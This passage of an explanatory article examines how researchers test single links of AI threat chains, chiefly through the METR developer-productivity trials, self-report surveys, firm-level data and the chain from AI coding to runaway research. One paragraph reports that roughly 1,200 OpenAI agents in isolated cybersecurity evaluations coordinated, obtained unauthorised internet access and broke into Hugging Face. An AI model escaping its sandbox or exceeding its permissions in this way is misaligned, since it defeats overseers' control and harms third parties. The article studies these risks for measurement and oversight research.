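# Testing the individual links of AI threat chains when the final outcome cannot be observed

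## What a threat chain is and how one link is tested

A threat chain is a proposed series of causal steps from an AI capability to a serious harm, called the final outcome. Warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own development all take this form. Each link in the chain is a claim that one state of affairs causes the next or makes it more likely. In most of the chains that worry people, the final outcome has never happened, so researchers test the links they can, usually one at a time.

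Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worked this way for decades under other names. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define a "risk scenario" as an ordered chain of events from one hazard to one concrete harm, which analysts break into stages that they can measure. They speak of "threat modelling" when the path usually includes an adversary who intends the harm. Threat chains in the wider sense need no adversary, and one of the most discussed has none:

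| Step | What someone could measure |
|---|---|
| AI tools speed up coding | Time per task, tasks finished, code merged |
| Faster coding speeds up AI research | Experiments run and projects completed, mostly from records that AI companies hold |
| Faster research speeds up capability gains | Benchmark scores, and the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Capabilities outrun safety checks | Proxies only, such as errors that slip past human review |

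In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for taking this chain seriously. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. If this loop is strong enough, years of progress happen in months, while people stop doing the work and lose the expertise they would need to catch mistakes.

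Some steps are measured much better than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and judged that the best-measured part of the loop is how capabilities respond to better algorithms. The hardest part to measure is how much more research gets done when the AI is more capable. The evidence on this includes surveys in which technical staff estimate their own speed-up, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomized trial instead.

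For the last row of the table, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies could estimate parts of it from researchers' time records, or by rechecking past work for AI-introduced errors that reviewers missed. Little such data exists so far.

### Why the final outcome yields no data

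A final outcome such as an intelligence explosion cannot be observed, most simply because it has not happened. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is possible, accept that productivity gains are still too small to start one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines benchmark results, now makes AI research about 9% more productive. Self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and think the gain per point is rising.

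Real incidents can come close to the end of a chain without testing it. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work through cybersecurity evaluations in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues reasonably cite the episode as an illustration of lost oversight. But the link being tested is that *faster research* makes checks fail, and a single failure cannot show whether that is true without a slower-moving case for comparison.

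Researchers cannot ethically cause the outcome on purpose. For example, they cannot give a novice a dangerous pathogen to see whether a chatbot helps the novice start an epidemic. Instead, they use a harmless organism in place of the pathogen, or a copy of a company's network in place of the real one. Each substitution makes the test somewhat less like the real harm.

The remaining option is to wait for the outcome, which is a bad option for some harms. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that data from an irreversible or global harm would arrive too late to use. They want developers to model in advance how risks turn into harms. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and the median score for risk identification, the category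 that includes this modelling, was 16%.

### What a link can claim

Some links are claims about what a model can do without a human user, such as finding a software vulnerability or planning a laboratory procedure.

Other links concern people who have access to the model. Testing these links means measuring uplift, the change in a person's speed or success on a task when they have access to AI, compared with having no AI or a weaker model. Uplift can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the term is used in different ways. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion poorly defined and hard to turn into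 a measurement. Even with a fixed definition, evaluators have to choose the task and the standard of success, and these choices depend on the attacker they have in mind. If the attacker is an unskilled person working alone with little money, for instance, success might mean finishing a protocol with limited, lower-quality reagents and no new equipment. A different attacker would require a different test, which would probably give a different result.

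Other links connect the task to a later outcome. Developers who write code faster may not ship more software, and a conversation that changes someone's stated opinion may not change their vote. These outcomes occur in a company or an electorate, often months later, and many other things affect them. People skip these links most easily because a striking result about a model or its users can seem to establish them too. Touzet and colleagues object to this habit, insisting that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and do not measure harm.

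### The main kinds of link test

**Capability tests** give a model a task and score the result. With each new release, Anthropic gives its model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results are strong evidence that the model can do this task but weak evidence about how much faster Anthropic's research goes, because someone had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, and research consists largely of choosing those.

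Randomized trials are the standard way to measure uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the AI or without it. They use the second group, called the control group, to estimate how the AI users would have done without the AI. Random assignment should balance skill and motivation between the groups, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the AI. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, the difference could instead come from how users and non-users already differed.

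The result comes with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. Suppose a trial finds that people with AI finish 20% sooner, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 35%. If researchers ran many such trials and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If the interval instead ran from 10% later to 50% sooner, the data would fit both a slowdown and a speedup, so reporting that the trial showed no effect would be a mistake.

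In trials of AI, the control group can get hold of the treatment, which is mostly not a problem in drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours, especially if the study pays bonuses for success. If the chatbots help, the measured difference between the groups shrinks and the trial understates uplift. Recruitment is also laborious. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, organisers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams (participants who play the attacker). A trial also covers only one model, one kind of participant and one set of tasks, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

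**Simulated exercises** put people or AI systems through a staged version of the event, such as an attack on a replica network. They can run several steps in sequence, which exposes problems between steps that separate tests miss. How well the results apply to a real event depends on how realistic the exercise is, especially whether it includes active defenders.

**Observational studies** use records of what people did outside an experiment. They are often the only way to study the later links, where researchers cannot randomly assign companies or voters. Anthropic's records show the typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. The records also lack a control group of similar engineers at the company who worked without the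 AI over those two years. Such a large rise is hard to explain without the AI, but the records cannot show how much of it the AI caused.

**Self-report** is the easiest method and the least reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Respondents had to estimate what they would have produced without AI, and the poll did not check those estimates. The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers is a reason to want such a check.

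### From links to a chain

Suppose that a harm requires every step of a chain. The probability of the whole is then the product of each step's probability *given that the earlier steps succeeded*:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Touzet and colleagues quote a three-step version for AI misuse, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if it is misused.

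The probability of completing a chain falls quickly as steps are added. Five steps at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that modest gains in the reliability of each step can also make much longer chains feasible. At 90% per step, the probability of completing the chain drops below 50% at the seventh step, while at 99% it stays above 50% until the sixty-ninth.

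Some chains describe how strongly one thing affects another, and the strengths of their links also multiply. Cunningham and colleagues give each link in the AI research loop an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in an input causes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more capability produced 0.5% more research effort, and 1% more effort produced 0.5% more capability. One trip round the loop would then return 0.25% more capability, while self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1%. A good trial could confirm either link, but the acceleration would still die out.

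The product rule is hard to apply mainly because of the word "given". The rule requires each step's success rate from the state the earlier steps left behind, but a test of one step in isolation starts from a clean setup that the experimenter has prepared. Sinha and colleagues measured something close to this difference. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in that experiment made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then. Fewer than half did, so its average success rate per turn, given no earlier mistakes, was under 95.5%.

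Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, which was part of the problem. This effect does not enter the product, which covers only runs with no errors so far. But even when the researchers supplied an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. The models in this experiment answered without reasoning first, and models that reason did far better even in 2025, so the specific numbers are dated, but the lesson about isolated tests does not depend on them.

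Multiplying the success rates from separate tests can also underestimate the danger, even when each test is run properly. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. If two steps are tested separately on the whole group, each has a success rate of 50%, and multiplying gives 25%. The true rate for completing both steps is 41%, because the attackers who get through the first step are mostly skilled, and their success rate at the second is 82%.

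A sound test of one link can still give a number that is too high or too low for the chain. Results from separate tests can be combined only under conditions that the tests seldom check. When a trial or an exercise confirms one link, what can we conclude about the chain?

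## Developer speed: the METR trials of 2025 and 2026

The first link in the chain from AI coding tools to runaway AI research is fairly easy to test in a randomized trial, because the tasks take hours and nobody gets hurt. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has run three such experiments in under two years. The first produced a clear result that contradicted the average forecasts of both developers and outside experts. METR does not trust the numbers from the second, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In the third, a pilot, METR no longer asked developers to work without AI.

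### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes to the code). The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new code.

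Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use any AI tools they liked, including none, or had to work without generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They reported their own working hours, including time spent on fixes after another developer's review, and most of them recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

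Because the researchers randomized tasks and not people, every developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers mostly cancelled out. That is how a trial with only 16 people could produce a usable result. It also mattered that the list of tasks came before the coin flip. A developer with AI might write longer code, or split one job into three, and a count of lines or jobs would then rise even if they had got no more done. In this trial the job was already on the list, and the researchers measured how long it took:

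change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the data fit a trivial slowdown or a severe one, but not a speedup.

The raw average times show a slowdown of 34%. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this. Other estimation methods also gave a slowdown, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

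The developers predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the study and asked them to predict the result, offering higher pay for better predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine learning experts 38%.

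The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a decent idea of which tasks would take long. But they misjudged how AI would change those times, and weeks of using it did little to correct the error.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Screen recordings showed that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and a somewhat larger share idle.

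Becker and colleagues then examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

1. Developers were too optimistic about AI.
2. They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. They slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with.
3. The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
4. The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
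5. Much of what a contributor needs to know about these projects exists only in people's heads, where the AI had no access to it.

Developers in the AI condition were free to ignore the AI. Someone who knew exactly when it would help, and cared only about speed, would have used it only then, and so could hardly have been slower on average. A slowdown therefore suggests that people misjudged the tool or wanted something other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a good reason to use it, but the researchers could not tell how much this contributed to the slowdown.

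There is some evidence, though not decisive, that the slowdown wasn't due to the developers' inexperience with the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before the study, but 93% had used chatbots and similar tools. Becker and colleagues gave them basic training, found a similar slowdown among those who had already used Cursor, and saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. However, splitting 16 people into subgroups leaves very few in each, and the researchers warn against relying on any single one of these comparisons. They also couldn't rule out that better prompting, or setups that let the model make more attempts, would have produced a speedup.

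The evidence for other explanations was weaker. The researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. Some developers thought being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI, but those who reported normal use slowed down about as much.

Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows down most developers, and they say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to speed up even the developers in the study. They already had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on its own, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the study's projects, though it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

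### Why earlier trials found speedups

Most earlier experiments had found that AI made developers more productive. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reported a 56% speedup from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript that passed automatic tests the participants could see. There was no existing project to understand, so five years of experience with a particular codebase would not have helped, and the model had probably seen many similar servers in training.

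Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), avoided this problem by running three field experiments on developers' ordinary work. They counted pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review. Other field studies counted commits or lines of code, and together these studies found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise such counts without anyone getting more done. In the 2025 METR trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI. By that measure they would have looked more productive with AI, even allowing for the extra time they took.

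The participants also differed in experience. Studies of AI at work tend to find that less experienced workers gain the most, and METR had deliberately recruited highly experienced developers. So the 2025 result doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong. AI probably did help people write a simple web server in 2023. Neither percentage measures the effect of AI on coding in general.

### What the trial meant for AI research

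The trial tested the first link of the chain from AI coding tools to faster AI research, and for these developers in early 2025 the link failed. That failure would extend to the whole chain only if AI research depended on the same kind of work, done by similar people with the same tools.

AI research differs in some ways from the work in the trial. A lot of research code is new and short, and a researcher may throw it away after one experiment, so it is more like the small new projects on which Becker and colleagues thought a large speedup was possible. But AI companies also maintain large, complicated systems for training and running models, and the engineers who know those systems best may be in much the same position as the developers in the trial. We can't determine the average effect across both kinds of work from the trial.

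It also measured how long a person took when using AI. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a multi-step task on its own) finishes a job while the researcher does something else, the research can go faster even though the researcher is no quicker at any given task. This was mostly hypothetical with the agents of early 2025, because someone still had to finish the agents' work.

The later links need their own tests, because faster tasks may not mean more finished software. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the effect on AI progress separately, using evidence from inside one company.

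The trial weakened one argument for the chain, that AI must be speeding up research because researchers say it speeds them up. The developers in the trial also said that AI had sped them up, and on average they were wrong.

### The follow-up

Results like these go out of date within months, so METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure how newer tools affected developers' speed. By then open-source developers were increasingly using agentic tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision.

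Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe what happened. Ten of the original developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. The 57 developers worked on over 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository is the store that holds a project's code). As before, they described each task in advance and a random draw decided whether they could use AI. METR (2026) estimated the effect separately for returning and new developers:

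| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero, so neither group's data rule out a small slowdown.

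The change between the first two rows is more informative than the second row alone. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that chance would seldom produce a swing from +19% to −18%. However, the ten developers who returned may have been slowed down less than the other six to begin with. The change is still some evidence that AI had become more useful to developers like these.

The third row fits the explanation for the 2025 slowdown less well. If mature projects and deep familiarity caused the slowdown, developers on newer and smaller projects should have gained more than the returning group, but their estimated gain is smaller. The intervals overlap so much that this may be noise. The difference may also reflect who took part and which tasks they submitted, a problem METR considers severe enough to make all the estimates unreliable.

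### How the control group disappeared

The first problem was recruitment. Developers had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share refused. Those who refused were presumably the ones who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, the remaining participants were people whom AI helps less, and the trial understated the average speedup.

Those who did join could still choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Holding back such tasks also lowers the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 80,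 a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial finds a saving of only 5%.

Randomization doesn't fix this, because it makes the comparison fair only among the tasks that developers submit. The estimate of 5% is correct for those tasks, but it isn't an estimate for the developers' work as a whole.

Worse, the error can grow as AI improves. Suppose a better model cuts the time needed by 80% on eight of the ten tasks and by 5% on the other two. The true saving is now 65%, but if the developer keeps those eight tasks out of the trial, the trial still finds 5%. A series of such trials could show no change while the true saving more than tripled.

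METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Someone who might have agreed to work without AI for $150 could well refuse at $50, so the cut probably made both kinds of selection worse and again led the trial to understate the speedup. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut a lesser one. Since both changed between the two trials, the data can't separate their effects.

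It was also unclear how many hours developers should report for each task, because those who use agents often work on something unrelated while they wait, and some run several agents at once. If they count all the time until the agent finishes, they include time spent on other work, and AI looks slower than it is. But counting only the minutes spent typing instructions may leave out the effort of keeping track of the agent, which makes AI look faster than it is. METR says only that these times are unreliable.

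METR considered some other problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The unfinished tasks were probably slow ones, so leaving them out makes work without AI look quicker than it was. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which could bias the result in either direction. Some took on different kinds of task because they had agents. Time saved on a task they would otherwise have skipped may not be worth much, so in those cases the time saving may overstate the benefit.

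METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup, and very weak evidence of its size. One objection is that the lower bound relies on developers knowing where AI helps them, and the 2025 trial found that they didn't. I think this objection has some force against the refusals, which may reflect enthusiasm as much as benefit. It has less force against the withheld tasks, because a developer can easily misjudge a 20% effect on a two-hour job but is unlikely to mistake a 20-hour job for a two-hour one.

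Developers who would have worked without AI stay out of the study or withhold their most relevant tasks. In biology trials, by contrast, the concern is that members of the control group secretly use a chatbot. One developer in the METR study compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR is considering shorter, more intense experiments at higher pay. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either with or without AI throughout. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

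### Asking people instead

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. In this survey, which needed no control group, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

METR also asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, in three differently worded questions, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. These are lower than the reported speedups for a good reason: people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose someone spends 10% of their week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and does the rest of their work at normal speed. That week's work would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks without AI, so they can honestly report a nearly fourfold speedup. But they would never have made the website without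 AI, and it may matter little to their project. The value of the work is harder for people to estimate, but it is closer to what we want to know when we ask whether AI speeds up AI research.

METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared self-reports like these with measured times for the same people doing the same work. Developers in that trial believed they had saved 20% of their time but had taken 19% longer, a gap of about 40 percentage points.

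A threefold speedup means spending 67% less time. If the 2026 respondents overestimated the time they saved by the same 40 points, the true saving would be 27%, or a speedup of about 1.4 times. This is only an illustration, because the 40-point gap comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on short tasks, and nobody has measured whether it has since grown or shrunk. The follow-up trial can't settle this because it is missing the people and tasks with the highest claimed speedups.

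There are other signs of exaggeration. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

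The survey also has a selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The trial probably lost many of the keenest users, while the survey may include too many of them, which may explain why the trial's estimates are small and the survey's are large. The true figure for most developers could lie between them, but these two sources aren't enough to determine where.

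METR has also looked for evidence that depends less on memory. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to see whether she could use them to estimate an upper bound on productivity gains. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

The same difficulty affects a proposal on the forum LessWrong. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests drawing up a fixed set of tasks, estimating how long each would take a person without AI, and paying engineers to do them with each new model. For example, a basic JavaScript interpreter might count as 80 hours of unaided work. A round of 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000. This is cheap, and because the tasks and estimates stay the same, the method would work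 well for comparing one model with the next. But if the interpreter would really take 40 hours unaided, every speedup calculated from the 80-hour estimate would be double the true figure.

### Comparing two models

METR's newest design has no condition without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud (30 November 2026), describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) run as fast as possible.

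People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids much of what went wrong in the follow-up. Participants don't have to give up AI, so keen users have less reason to refuse, and they can't hold back tasks because the researchers choose the task. Counting only active human time also removes some of the confusion about agents, since it excludes the hours when an agent works alone. The task is also much closer to AI research than fixing a bug in an open-source project is.

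But it answers a different question. The result tells us how much faster people were with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, and says nothing about how either compares with no AI. If we want that comparison, we need to multiply:

speedup of Fable 5 over no AI = 1.8 × speedup of Opus 4.6 over no AI

The second factor is unknown for this task. If people with Opus 4.6 worked twice as fast as people without AI, then those with Fable 5 worked 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead made people take 19% longer, as the early-2025 tools did for the open-source developers, then those with Fable 5 worked only about 1.5 times as fast. Such a slowdown seems unlikely to me for a model released a year later and a task like this one, but the pilot can't exclude it.

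The 1.8 is also a ratio of times, so it may exaggerate the difference in what people achieved. When people try to make a script faster, they often find the big improvements early and then struggle for small ones. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all of its progress by the fifth hour and spent the last three gaining another 2%. A Fable 5 group that was only slightly ahead could then match that final result in 4.4 hours. The speedup would be real, but it would matter little unless the researchers had something more useful to do with the time saved.

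This is one task whose goal and measure of success were set in advance, much like Anthropic's test of how well its models can speed up code. METR presents the pilot as a test of a method and includes it in a series of notes that it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

This method looks promising for tracking how quickly this link is getting stronger. METR could repeat the comparison whenever a new model comes out, using the previous one as the control, as long as Anthropic keeps the older model available and people are still willing to use it. Multiplying the results would give the total gain since Opus 4.6, provided the tasks stayed comparable. To convert that into a gain over working without AI, METR would still need at least one group of people willing to do the task by hand.

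## From faster coding to more finished software

Before a developer's code becomes finished software, other people have to review, test and release it, and the software may matter little if nobody uses it. In 2026, three research teams followed the effects of AI coding tools into these later stages. All three found that developers produced more code with AI. The two teams that also measured finished software found a much smaller gain there, or no detectable gain.

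### Pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a gain at one link that shows up as a gain at the next. Suppose the programmers on a team write 10 changes a week, and their reviewers have time to check 12. AI then doubles the programmers' output to 20, but the team finishes only 12. Coding has risen by 100% and finished work by 20%, so the pass-through is 20%. If a better model doubles coding again, to 40 changes, the team still finishes 12, and none of the second gain passes through.

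Dividing one percentage by another gets misleading when the gains are large, because percentage gains compound. Economists often use logarithms instead:

pass-through = ln(1 + later gain) ÷ ln(1 + earlier gain)

For the team above, this gives ln(1.2) ÷ ln(2), or about 0.26. At a value of 0.5, coding would have to grow fourfold for finished work to double.

### Coding and output at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as commits, calendar entries and progress on assigned tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms. Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes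 at firms after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all.

Assistants that suggest code had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues and resolved "epics", which are whole features or projects, in the task-tracking program Jira. Firms resolve an issue once its code is running in the live product. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the data also fit no change. Their estimates make an increase above 12% unlikely, though a 12% increase would still be about half the 23% gain in pull requests. Issues could also have become bigger, which would hide a gain in output. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict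 how long each issue should take, and the average predicted time hadn't changed.

Firms might instead have kept output constant and employed fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they can only rule out a fall of more than 13.8%. The data are therefore consistent with firms producing the same output with 10% fewer engineers, which would be a real productivity gain.

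*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of US software engineers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. This estimate is compatible with Chen and Stratton's result, because a slowdown that affects adopters and non-adopters equally would not show up in their comparison of the two groups.

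Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. A longer queue could explain the delays, but not why a larger share of updates needed revision. The updates were probably not much bigger, since lines of code rose only slightly more than pull requests did. So reviewers had more updates to review, and each one may have needed more work. Their model allows for both effects by letting AI change the quality of code as well as the quantity.

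### From commits to releases and downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' activity changed. Their main estimate was the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, because people often experiment heavily with a new tool at first.

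| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents (2025) | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents (2025) | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not estimated |

A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software that other people can use. Demirer and colleagues add up the rounded effects of all three generations of tools and report 180% more commits and 30% more releases. Pass-through from commits to releases is therefore 30/180, or 17%, and on the log scale it is ln(1.3) ÷ ln(2.8), or about a quarter.

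This ratio is only illustrative. The 180% gain is a sum of average effects, though Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes it as "up to 180%", which readers could take for the gain of the most successful developers. The developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were mostly not the ones who adopted agents in 2025, and the sum also includes commits written by autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Interactive agents alone give a better comparison. With them, developers made 109% more commits and 20% more releases, which is again a ratio of about a quarter on the log scale.

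Even then, the two figures describe different groups. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, and most had not. Those who had were probably among the more active developers, and the most active quarter of developers raised their commits by only 62% with interactive agents. If the developers with earlier releases also raised their commits by 62%, the pass-through is nearly 0.4.

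Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

For small changes, θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, extra input is a poor replacement, so human effort limits how much a stage can produce. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results.

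With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Applying the formula at all five stages between lines of code and releases reduces the gain to about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same because the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests are larger than the model predicts. But they call the model highly stylised, and it uses the same two values at every stage.

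They also looked at whether people used the extra software. Before agents became common, Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. By April 2026, it was gaining about 100,000. Google's app store and the store for Chrome browser extensions grew more slowly. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%.

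The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more time for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. The store data also omit software that companies write for themselves. A research tool that ten people use every day could be very valuable without appearing in download counts.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The share that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same.

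The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though the target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

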